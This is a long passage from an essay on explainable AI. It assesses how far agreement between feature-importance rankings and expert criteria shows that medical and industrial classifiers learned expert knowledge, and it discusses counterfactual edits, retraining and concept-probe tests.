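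The deep network scored 10 with permutation importance, 28 with LIME and 81 with SHAP. Mehari and colleagues conclude that permutation importance generally performs poorly, but the task may partly explain this result. The test set had only about 107 patients, and the network classified all of them correctly. Several features carry much the same information, so shuffling one of them may not reduce accuracy at all. Many features would then tie at zero, and their order would be arbitrary. The results for left bundle branch block also suggest ties. Permutation importance ranked the height of the R wave in lead I 56th for all four kinds of model it was used on, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless the software sorted tied features by their position in the table.

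### The T wave in left bundle branch block

Half of the 20 methods scored 33 for left bundle branch block when only the 14 listed features counted. A ranking scores 33 if it puts QRS duration first and four unlisted features after it, and about one in six random rankings scores at least that much. The shape of the T wave, an unlisted feature, was in the top five for 12 methods in lead I and for 10 in lead V6. Mehari and colleagues call this result surprising and say that clinicians don't use T wave shape for this diagnosis.

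The feature encodes whether the T wave points up, down or both. In lead I, 99% of healthy people had a single upright wave, while in 96% of the patients the wave was inverted or began with a downward part. T-wave shape therefore separates the two groups, as the methods indicated, so its absence from the expert list needs explaining.

One possible explanation is that T-wave shape stands in for QRS duration, but their correlations (−0.82 in lead I and −0.79 in lead V6) are weak evidence for this. Two features that both change with a disease will correlate in any dataset that is half patients and half healthy people. If they are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the diagnosis. From the published percentages, T-wave shape in lead I has a correlation of about −0.92 with the diagnosis. For QRS duration, an AUC of 0.996 implies a correlation of about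 0.88 if the values are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. The product is −0.81, and the same calculation for lead V6 gives −0.79, so the shared link with the disease is enough to produce the reported correlations. The generous score therefore partly rewards any feature that separates patients from healthy people.

T-wave shape may instead be a real sign that the textbook rule omits. Mehari and colleagues note that textbooks may list conditions sufficient for a diagnosis rather than every change that comes with the disease. When the left ventricle receives its signal late and by an unusual route, it also recovers in an unusual order, which changes the shape of the T wave. Cardiologists are familiar with inverted T waves in these patients, even though the textbook rule is based on the QRS complex.

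The task was also easier than a cardiologist's. The classifiers only had to tell patients from healthy people, whereas a doctor has to rule out other diseases, many of which also change the T wave. Among the patients with AV block, for example, only 52% had a single upright T wave in lead I. In a companion study, the classifiers had to separate healthy people and all three conditions from one another. T-wave shape was no longer among the five features that most often ranked high for left bundle branch block, but the slope of the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, was among them for three leads. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers hadn't standardised the features in that study, which affected some of the rankings. Still, the two explanations are compatible. An inverted T wave is a consequence of the block, and it distinguishes these patients well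 from healthy people but less well from other patients. The slope of the ST segment isn't on the expert list either, so a mismatch remained in the harder task.

Part of the problem is how the researchers turned the textbook rule into a list of features. The rule requires a notched or single-peaked QRS complex in certain leads, and the list represents this by the heights of waves. Two of the 14 listed features, the R wave in lead I and the second R wave in lead V6, had the lowest AUCs of all 117 features (both 0.50). The Gaussian process, which had the highest score on this list, ranked the V6 feature second, so 27 of its 60 points came from a feature that is useless by itself. It is unknown whether the feature was useful to the model in combination with others.

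### When the attribution method causes the mismatch

Importance scores can also differ from expert criteria because the scores misdescribe the model. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) looked for this in networks that read the raw heart trace. They trained one network for each of four conditions, using the same public database as Mehari and colleagues. The expert standard was the part of the heartbeat that doctors should inspect under clinical guidelines, and cardiologists checked its boundaries. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle, that part is the nearly flat ST segment. For the two bundle branch blocks, it is the QRS complex, which contains the tallest peaks.

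They measured coverage, the share of the positive attribution scores that falls inside the expert region, and rescaled it so that random scores give 0% and perfect agreement 100%:

(coverage − coverage of random scores) / (100% − coverage of random scores).

| Source of the scores | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-ε | 25% | −54% | 96% | 91% |
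| Integrated Gradients | −9% | −15% | 94% | 72% |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 57% | 42% | 81% | 64% |
| Height of the trace, no network | −33% | −5% | 42% | 22% |

Nine of the 13 methods were worse than chance on at least one condition. Gumpfer and colleagues attribute this to multiplying by the input or comparing it with a baseline, which gives tall peaks high scores, much as the bright watermark scored high in networks that didn't rely on it. The SIGN variant multiplies by the input's sign and ignores its size. For the same network and the same patients with ischaemia, LRP-ε placed 4.6% of the scores in the ST segment and its SIGN variant placed 63.8%, so at least one of them misidentifies what the network uses.

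That doesn't prove the SIGN variant right, because Gumpfer and colleagues measured plausibility, not faithfulness. Good agreement can also be accidental. For right bundle branch block, the height of the trace alone, without any network, gets 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, because the guideline region happens to contain the tallest peaks. Most of these methods would have looked good if tested only on the bundle branch blocks.

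In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) studied two networks that use heart ultrasound to estimate how much of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They checked whether high overlap with an expert's tracing of the ventricle goes together with reliance on the traced region. They measured the chance level of overlap by scoring random maps in the same way, rather than calculating it from the area of the tracing. The highlighted regions overlapped the tracing 3.55 times as much as chance for one network and 4.20 times for the other.

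They then replaced the ventricle in every frame with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the image. This changed the first network's estimate twice as much as replacing an equally large region elsewhere, and the second network's estimate six times as much. The second network therefore relied on the ventricle three times as much as the first, even though their overlaps were similar. The overlap also did not identify the patients for whom the first network relied on the ventricle (AUC 0.52), but it did so moderately well for the second network (AUC 0.67).

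Han and Kim also considered whether the expert's tracing was too narrow and left out real evidence that a network might use. They looked for cases in which replacing the highlighted region outside the tracing changed the estimate but replacing the ventricle did not. These made up 3.3% of cases for one network and 4.8% for the other. Incomplete annotation was therefore a minor problem here, unlike in the T-wave example.

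### Comparisons outside cardiology

Physics can also supply the expert standard. When a ball bearing has a crack in its outer ring, the balls hit the crack at a frequency that engineers can calculate from the rotation speed and the bearing's shape. Engineers look for peaks at that frequency and its multiples in a processed version of the vibration signal. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) broke down the attribution scores of three neural networks by frequency and measured the share that fell on the frequencies engineers check.

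All three networks were trained on artificially damaged bearings and found more than 99% of the faults in that data. On bearings with real wear, the convolutional network found 96% of the faults, a recurrent network 81% and a fully connected network 64%. Ranking the networks by the share of attribution on the engineers' frequencies gives the same order, but a random order of three networks would match one time in six. The shares were also much lower for faults that the engineers' own analysis misses, so the networks evidently used other signs as well. A low share is not a defect for those faults.

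The match did not ensure good results at a new rotation speed, where the convolutional network found only 58% of the faults, with almost no false alarms. A simple program based on the engineers' rule found 84% but raised many more false alarms, so their F1 scores were about equal (0.73 for the network and 0.74 for the program). However, Decker and colleagues had tuned the program's threshold to each dataset.

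*Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, by Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi, compares whole rankings with expert opinion, using data from tissue-paper machines. Production experts and data analysts agreed on whether each feature should have high, medium or low importance for predicting the tissue's bulk and its resistance. If they had rated three features as high, the top three in a ranking counted as high, and so on down the list. The score was the share of features whose level in the ranking matched the agreed one. SHAP did well for bulk and slightly worse for resistance, and the researchers' own method did better in most comparisons. Given the published levels, a random ranking would score 36% for bulk and 38% for resistance on average, so a score of 50% would be modest.

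*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) covers six tasks from medicine, psychology and cosmology. It tests a preliminary step, whether programs can combine pixels, words or measurements into groups that mean something to experts, such as an organ in a picture of gallbladder surgery. For the medical images, a group's score is the area it shares with the best-matching expert region, divided by the total area the two cover. Each pixel gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does, and the final score is the average over all pixels.

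On the surgery pictures, where surgeons had outlined the organs, the best grouping method scored 0.36, while putting the entire picture into one group scored 0.46. For maps of matter in the universe, the formula used as the standard gave higher scores to groups made up only of dense regions or only of empty ones. Random groups scored 0.55, and no method scored above 0.56. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods agree poorly with experts, but these baselines show that the measure sometimes fails to distinguish a good grouping from a trivial one.

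The text version, *T-FIX* by Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), scores the explanations that language models write for their answers. An evaluating model splits each explanation into claims. Claims without support in the data score 0, and the others score 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how well they fit a list of expert criteria. One criterion for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are at greater risk. Across six models and four ways of prompting them, average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology, but from 0.22 to 0.77 in medicine. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent relation between these scores and the accuracy of the answers. A written explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a high score is better evidence of what the model can write than of what it used.

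### How far experts agree with one another

Most of these comparisons treat the expert standard as a single correct answer. Mehari and colleagues chose their textbook because it was simple and clear, and they note that other sources give slightly different conditions. Jin and colleagues leave conflicting expert opinions to future work. The ten experts behind *T-FIX* reached a consensus, but they started from criteria that a language model had drafted from the literature, and they left about 90% of them unchanged. People who edit a shared draft will probably agree more than people who each write their own list.

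Cardiologists who worked separately agreed much less. In *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (2025), two experienced cardiologists marked the segments of heart traces that mattered for the diagnosis. Their top 20 segments overlapped by 41.8% on average. The network's top 20, ranked by its attention weights, overlapped by 36.0% with one cardiologist's choice and by 20.5% with the other's. The network therefore nearly matches an expert when compared with the first cardiologist, but falls far short when compared with the second. No ranking could overlap completely with both, so 100% would not be a sensible goal.

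Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep the experts independent of the model in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*. Two experts annotated 20 heart traces without seeing the recorded diagnosis or the network's prediction. The researchers measured the overlap between the experts' markings and those of each attribution method with the Dice score, which is twice the shared length divided by the combined length of the two markings. The best method reached 0.47 on the standard traces, and 0.56 after the researchers combined the attribution scores from all leads and projected them onto a three-dimensional view of the heart.

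These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. A map that marks the whole trace has a Dice score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of the trace that the experts marked. If they had marked 31%, that map would also score 0.47. Dobiczek and colleagues also chose the method and cut-off that gave the highest scores on the same 20 cases. The rank correlation between attribution scores and annotations, which needs no cut-off, was only about 0.2. In the three-dimensional view, the overlap was higher when the diagnoses differed (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). The researchers suggest that the network can locate the abnormal part of the trace and still draw the wrong conclusion.

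It also matters whether experts judge the features before or after seeing the ranking. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) reports that clinical review found 18 of a model's top 20 features consistent with the known signs of APDS, a rare inherited immune disorder. The other two were tetanus and rhonchi (rattling sounds in the airways). The reviewers then interpreted rhonchi as a likely result of the lung infections common in these patients. This interpretation is reasonable, but someone who knows the disease could probably find a similar link for many features outside the top 20. In the tissue-paper study, the experts had already rated the importance of every feature, so a ranking that put one they considered unimportant first would have counted as an error.

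## How strong agreement with experts is as evidence

A reviewer who can find a medical reason for any feature will approve of every ranking, including one from a model that has learned nothing. Approval of this kind can't support premise 4, that agreement with experts would be unlikely if the model had not learned what they know. How much a match counts for depends on two probabilities: how likely it is if the model has learned the experts' rule, and how likely it is if the model hasn't. Bayes' theorem combines them:

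odds after the match = odds before · P(match | learned) / P(match | not learned).

Suppose the odds are even at first, and a match has a probability of 0.9 if the model has learned the rule and 0.7 if it hasn't. A match then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the probability that the model has learned the rule from 50% to 56%. A mismatch would be more informative. It has a probability of 0.1 if the model has learned the rule and 0.3 if it hasn't, so it would lower the probability from 50% to 25%.

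| P(match \| not learned) | Probability after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

Many weak matches can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Twelve independent matches with a likelihood ratio of 1.29 each would raise the probability from 50% to 95%. But the rankings that Syed and colleagues computed on five splits and a second dataset are not independent, because whatever makes one classifier rank glucose first makes the others do the same.

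Studies rarely estimate how likely a model that hasn't learned the rule is to match the experts. A random ranking is a poor substitute for such a model, because the model may still be accurate and so rank predictive features highly. In the ECG study, for example, a chi-square test came close to the textbook list for right bundle branch block without any trained model. A match can also be about as likely whether or not a model has learned the rule. In the hand X-ray study, networks that relied on a hospital tag and normal networks had similar scores for the anatomy that radiologists inspect.

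### Why a match is likely without the rule

Experts usually choose the features. A well-known diabetes dataset describes 768 women by number of pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skinfold thickness, insulin, body mass index, family history and age. A doctor could justify any of these as a risk factor, so the top three will make medical sense in any ranking, whether or not the model has learned anything. Agreement would be stronger evidence if experts had named three of the eight features beforehand, because a random ranking would put those three on top, in any order, only one time in 56.

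Experts' criteria often define the labels, too. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood glucose, so once we know a diabetes classifier is accurate, we learn little from seeing glucose at the top of its ranking. A paper that presents the accuracy and the ranking as separate reasons to trust the model is largely counting the same evidence twice.

Even when the labels record outcomes such as deaths rather than experts' judgments, one or two features may correlate so strongly with the outcome that any reasonable training procedure finds them. Experts know about these features because of the same correlation.

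### Comparing the model with the data alone

Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2025), in *Does the Model Say What the Data Says?*, propose ranking the features a second time without the model. For each feature, they compute the standardised difference between the two outcome groups:

Δ = (average in group 1 − average in group 0) / pooled standard deviation.

If glucose averages 140 mg/dL among women with diabetes and 110 among the others, with a standard deviation of 30 in both groups, the averages differ by one standard deviation, so Δ is 1. The features are ordered by the size of Δ, and this order is compared with the model's ranking using Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones). This comparison was tried on the diabetes data and on passenger records from the *Titanic*, where the outcome was survival.

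| Model's ranking, compared with the data-only ranking | *Titanic*, 7 features | Diabetes, 8 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.607 | 0.952 |
| Decision tree, impurity importance | 0.642 | 0.761 |

With eight features, a correlation of 0.952 means that the two rankings differ only by two swaps of adjacent features. The *Titanic* figures are much weaker evidence of agreement, since a random order of seven features reaches a correlation of 0.607 about one time in twelve. Salgado and colleagues suggest that the *Titanic* models may have learned interactions, for instance between age, sex and passenger class, which a comparison of averages can't show.

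For premise 4, a high correlation is a reason for less confidence in the model, although they treat it as a reason for more. Simple arithmetic on the diabetes data is enough to single out glucose and body mass index, so a SHAP ranking that does the same is evidence about these patients and hardly any evidence about what the network learned. The network was right for only 72.7% of the test patients, while always answering "no diabetes" would be right for about 65%.

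A match between the model and experts is more informative when the data-only ranking misses it. In the two-coin example, where the outcome depends on whether the coins differ, Δ is zero for both. A model that gives both a high score has learned that they matter in combination, which the averages don't show. Δ also misses U-shaped effects, such as a risk that rises at both high and low body temperature. Salgado and colleagues point out that a feature can rank highly on Δ because of a confounder, so the data-only ranking is a baseline for comparison, not a list of right answers.

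### Choices made after seeing the ranking

Researchers decide how many top features to inspect and whether a feature counts if it is merely correlated with an expert criterion. Suppose a model has 20 features, a guideline lists three of them, and each of the three has one close correlate among the rest. The researchers declare a match if at least two features that count are near the top. A random ranking would pass this often:

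| Features inspected | Only the 3 listed features count | The 3 correlates count too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 3 | 5% | 20% |
| Top 5 | 14% | 48% |
| Top 10 | 50% | 93% |

Any of these standards could be reasonable if the researchers chose it before seeing the ranking. If they choose afterward, they can move down or to the right in the table until they reach a standard that the ranking meets.

Trying several attribution methods has a similar effect. Suppose a single analysis produces a match with probability 0.9 if the model has learned the rule and 0.3 if it hasn't, so that a match raises the probability from 50% to 75%. A researcher who runs four independent analyses and reports the best one will find a match 76% of the time even if the model hasn't learned the rule. The reported match then raises the probability only to 57%. Real analyses of the same model overlap, so the loss is usually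 smaller. But people do choose methods this way. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners in which 32% chose an explanation method by how plausible its output was. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

The experts' opinions can also change once they see the scores. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, asked 153 property experts how much features such as a balcony add to the price of a flat, both before and after the experts estimated prices for eight other flats. Some worked without help, some saw a program's price predictions, and some saw both the predictions and SHAP values. The experts who saw SHAP values moved their estimates towards them, while predictions alone had no such effect. The effect was about 50% stronger when a SHAP value had the same sign as the expert's earlier estimate, but only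 if the expert had been confident in that estimate. An expert who is asked for criteria after seeing a ranking may therefore repeat part of it.

To avoid these problems, researchers could ask the experts for a list before anyone computes the ranking, including features that should not matter. They could also choose the attribution method, the cut-off and the treatment of correlated features in advance. Anyone could then work out how often a random ranking would pass, and whether the data-only ranking passes too. However, a list made in advance doesn't help if the labels were assigned using the diagnostic criterion itself. Diabetes is diagnosed from blood glucose, so a prediction that glucose will rank first in a diabetes classifier is almost certain to be right.

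### How people read importance scores

A strict standard helps little if readers don't notice when a ranking fails it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine an income classifier with either SHAP plots or a readable additive model. The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at 38. Only four participants questioned the jump. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

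The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. Both groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about equally ready for use. One participant explained why a rearranged chart made "actual sense". But people who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model itself was reasonable, so the wrong features did affect their judgment somewhat. Only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in the overall ranking measured. Participants with more experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

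Plots can even make people less accurate. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those given static plots, from SHAP or a readable model, spent a fifth as much time on the task as a group without such tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, which means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. A familiar feature at the top of a ranking could easily be such an answer.

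Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed a table of loan requests to people with little knowledge of machine learning, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Each request had a predicted risk of default, and shading showed the SHAP value of each entry. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and rated their understanding again after seeing their results.

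| Group | Rating after exploring the table | Correct answers out of 8 | Rating after seeing the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 4.60 | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| Online | 4.75 | 2.66 | 3.64 |

Guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers on average. The online group's ratings hardly fell after participants answered the questions, but dropped once they learned how few they had got right. Chromik and colleagues call this an illusion of explanatory depth. Readers who approve of a feature-importance ranking are not normally tested in this way.

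Experts in a field don't necessarily judge explanations better. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university teachers about networks that predict which students will pass a course. The teachers ranked the features themselves and then chose the explanation they trusted most, without knowing whether it came from LIME, SHAP or neither. They didn't consistently prefer either method, and often chose the explanation that came from neither. They also disagreed about which explanations were most trustworthy.

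*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased predictions shown with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The biased predictions alone could have caused the whole drop, so it doesn't show that the explanations did harm.

In a study of fraud detection, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the usual tests of faithfulness did not predict which explanations reviewers considered clear, so a clear explanation may be no more faithful than a confusing one.

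Information can persuade people to follow a model even if it reveals nothing about how the model works. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 online participants the model's predictions and asked them to judge eight candidates. One group also saw accuracy figures, charts of each candidate's grades and other features, and profiles of similar candidates, all correct. This group followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for people who saw less. Nobody in any group fully worked out that the model used only race and gender.

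Correll and colleagues deliberately withheld the importance scores, which would have exposed the model, so their result isn't evidence against importance rankings. Better charts can also make people more critical. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with biased models, stating the direction and size of each feature's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and reduced trust by 0.26.

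Outside experiments, people often draw conclusions from the scores alone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes fieldwork at a company where managers called a model "useful" based only on its feature list. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research that used SHAP or LIME. Researchers interpreted the scores as the strength of a feature's influence in 97.8% of the papers and as its direction in 75.4%. In one type of claim the review describes, researchers recommend features with a positive average SHAP value because they supposedly increase the outcome. But in a linear model, every feature's SHAP values average to zero over the data, regardless of the feature's effect.

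### The dispute over plausibility

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues against using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. In a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced new methods, 68 of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

The main objection is that people and models may reach the same decision in different ways. Radiologists can point to the features they use, but a network may rely on different ones. Researchers who select the explanation method that agrees best with radiologists also get more of what the paper calls misleading explanations, which are plausible explanations of wrong predictions. These explanations give users a reason to accept the errors.

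Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases. If its explanations look plausible in 80% of the correct cases and 20% of the wrong ones, a plausible explanation raises the probability that the prediction is correct to 97%. If a new explanation method produces plausible explanations 95% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong, the probability stays at 90%. The new method would score higher on plausibility, but its explanations would no longer help anyone detect errors.

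The paper also accepts that plausible explanations can be easier to understand and can increase trust, but notes that people can understand an explanation they find implausible, and that persuasive errors may eventually damage trust in the whole system. It still allows plausibility as an intermediate step, provided that researchers check whether plausible explanations accompany correct predictions.

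These objections mainly concern how to choose an explanation method. They are weaker if researchers have already shown by other means that the method is faithful to the model. Agreement with experts can then be evidence about the model, though the ratio of the two probabilities limits its strength. The paper also accepts that optimising for plausible explanations may lead a model to learn features more like those people use.

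Comparing importance rankings with expert knowledge can be defended as ordinary scientific practice. An astronomer first points a new telescope at stars of known brightness, and correct readings are a reason to trust it because a faulty telescope would probably get them wrong. But importance rankings seldom face a test that a bad model would probably fail. In reply to a sceptical post about explainable AI on a Columbia University statistics blog, a reader cited a similar criticism from Watson (2020), who objects that explanation methods "do not even bother to quantify expected error rates", which makes it impossible to test explanations severely.

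A gross mismatch is more useful than a match. If a hospital code or a patient number tops the ranking, developers have good reason to look for an error in the data, and in the first table a mismatch usually changes the probability more than a match does. But readers can only spot a mismatch if they know what the ranking should look like. In an experiment with 200 people, feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*). A mismatch can also be a false alarm, caused by a suppressor or a real sign missing from the textbook.

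A third defence is that imperfect methods are often good enough. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use these methods until their theory is complete. In its author's experience, permutation importance, SHAP and feature-effect plots usually give a coherent picture of a model. The post also shows that SHAP values reproduce the known effects in linear and additive models.

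That last argument covers only models that people can already read. Jessica describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg about a version of SHAP that also scores combinations of features. This version recovers a model exactly if it includes combinations as large as the model's largest interaction. A deep network with many features could require more combinations than anyone could read, and ordinary SHAP averages over all of them. Von Luxburg concluded that the guarantees hold in cases where people hardly need explanations.

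Agreement between methods is good evidence that a ranking describes the model, but weak evidence that the model has learned the experts' rule. If a classifier flags everyone whose glucose is above 126, including healthy people who have just eaten, all the methods should still correctly rank glucose first.

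## Tests that go beyond the ranking

Testing the glucose classifier on a few patients who have just eaten would expose its error, which no ranking shows. To find such errors, researchers have to vary something, such as the training data, a patient's values or the hospital, and see how the predictions change.

### Removing a feature and retraining

The simplest test is to leave out a feature and retrain the model. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for such tests, also describes leaving out a whole group of features or training on one feature alone. Algeffari and colleagues, for example, left out the group of features recorded at the same time as the outcome.

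Removing features one at a time can miss the most important ones, because a correlated feature takes over. Take the earlier outcome 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.98. Without x₁, the best model's mean squared error rises only from 1.00 to 1.01, and the same happens without x₂. Without both, it rises to 1.99. *iLOCO* (2025) combines the three increases into one score:

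Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂ = 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.97.

A strongly negative score means the two features carry the same important information, while a positive score suggests an interaction. In the two-coin example, removing either coin alone, or both together, lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the score is +50.

Removing pixels from an image can give the classifier a new clue. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures the loss of accuracy. But if the deleted area has the outline of a tumour, the retrained network can use that outline to classify the image. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this kind of leak.

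Removing features and retraining the model bears on premise 3. If accuracy falls sharply without the hospital code or the timing of tests, the features with medical names were not enough to reach the original accuracy. If accuracy holds up without the experts' criteria, high accuracy can't be evidence that a model uses them. Both results are mostly about the data, because the retrained model is not the one under study.

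### Editing one feature

Researchers can study the original model by editing its inputs. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this with a model that predicts whether men treated for prostate cancer will survive ten years. They set one feature to the same value for every test patient, left the other features unchanged and averaged the predictions, then repeated this for each possible value. A plot of the average prediction against the feature's value is called a partial dependence plot.

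Researchers first asked five clinicians what to expect, and used the answers to choose nine features that should lower predicted survival as they rise, including tumour stage and PSA, a blood marker. The model, trained on 68,345 patients, had an AUC of 0.77, but its predicted survival rose and fell as stage and PSA increased. An importance ranking would have shown only that both features mattered.

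Because editing patients' data runs the model itself, it directly supports premise 1 and the parts of premise 5 about direction and thresholds. But averaging the results can hide opposite effects, as with x₁ · x₂, where the curve for x₁ is flat. Some edited patients also can't exist, such as a man whose tumour has spread further while his overall cancer stage remains the same.

Images have no feature columns to overwrite, so in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with a setting for each of seven features on a dermatology checklist. They moved one setting from 0 to 1, held the other six fixed and recorded how melanoma classifiers responded. Moving one setting could also change other features. When a second network scored the images, the pigmentation setting had changed pigmentation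 by 3.2 standard deviations and the blue-whitish veil, another sign of melanoma, by 7.2.

They also tried the test on classifiers for which they knew the right answer. They trained 16 classifiers to detect one checklist feature each, using pairs of images that differed in that feature and hardly at all in the other six. The edits identified the correct feature for all 16. An earlier attempt without such pairs had failed because a classifier meant to detect the veil had learned features that occur alongside it.

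As a second check, they trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses. Eleven of these responded most to pigmentation, although they had learned nothing about melanoma, so responding most to pigmentation is weak evidence of expertise. The size of the response was more informative. Relative to the spread of each classifier's outputs, it was about four times as large in the classifiers trained on real melanoma diagnoses as in those trained on shuffled ones.

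### The audit of skin-image classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), didn't decide in advance which features to edit. They audited five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes, two of them from smartphone apps:

1. For each classifier, they trained generative networks to turn each skin image into a pair of altered versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
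2. They discarded pairs that failed to produce the two answers or contained visible flaws.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in a randomised, blinded procedure. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared, and in which version.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in more than half the pairs. The lesion was usually darker in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. But the pairs also differed in the skin around the lesion, including its texture, brown spots, hair and pinkness. Some of these differences pushed one classifier towards "benign" and another towards "malignant". Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical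 Programs* (2024) that a classifier could learn to associate hair with melanoma if its training images happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects to the whole approach because an altered image can reflect the generator's behaviour as well as the classifier's. DeGrave and colleagues were able to rule this out for pinkness by using software to shift the colour of 20,260 real photographs. Pinker versions lowered one classifier's melanoma score and raised another's, as in the generated pairs. The researchers had no reliable way to edit most of the other attributes separately.

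Scanoma, one of the apps, agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, although other classifiers made more accurate predictions. All five classifiers did poorly on the one dataset known not to overlap with their training images.

The audit supports premise 3 better than a saliency map can, since colour and texture have no single location to highlight. It can miss patterns that dermatologists don't notice or can't name. The counts don't measure importance, because a subtle change that influences the classifier may go unnoticed.

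### Cases where the rule and the shortcut disagree

Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with ink before removing them. If a harmless mole has ink around it, a dermatologist's criteria would lead to a label of "benign", while a classifier relying on the ink would label it "melanoma". Rahman and colleagues cite a test of a certified network on such moles. The markings raised its melanoma scores, and the share of harmless lesions it classified correctly fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

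To run such a test, researchers work out what the expert rule and the suspected shortcut would each predict, select cases where the predictions differ, and see which one the model follows. This addresses premise 4, because a model that uses the shortcut will usually fail. Suppose a model that has learned the rule follows it in 90% of these cases, and a model that uses the shortcut does so in 10%. Each case in which the model follows the rule then multiplies the odds that it has learned the rule rather than the shortcut by 9. Three independent cases multiply those odds by 729, compared with 1.29 for the match between rankings in the earlier example.

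When an artefact almost always accompanies the disease, the test set contains very few cases of the disease without it, so researchers may have to collect or create more. They also have to suspect the shortcut before they can test for it.

### Data from another site

Testing at another hospital requires no such suspicion, and it supports premise 3 against any artefact specific to the place where the training data came from. One of the classifiers that Rahman and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.833 on new images from the collection it was trained on and 0.673 on images from another collection. A shortcut could cause such a drop, but so could a different mix of patients or a different definition of the disease.

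A stable AUC does not rule out shortcuts that work in every dataset, such as signs of the patient's sex. Repeating the edits on other data gives more detail. When Rahman and colleagues audited six classifiers trained on a second collection, all of them responded to the pigmentation setting, but only one responded clearly to the setting for regression, the scar-like areas where part of a lesion has faded. The same generator produced the images for both audits, so its errors could have affected both sets of results.

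### Concepts inside the model

Another group of tests looks for expert concepts in a network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the space of these numbers. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, uses it as follows:

1. Collect images that show a concept, such as an irregular pigment network, and random images for comparison. Record the activations z of one layer for each image.
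2. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary is the CAV.
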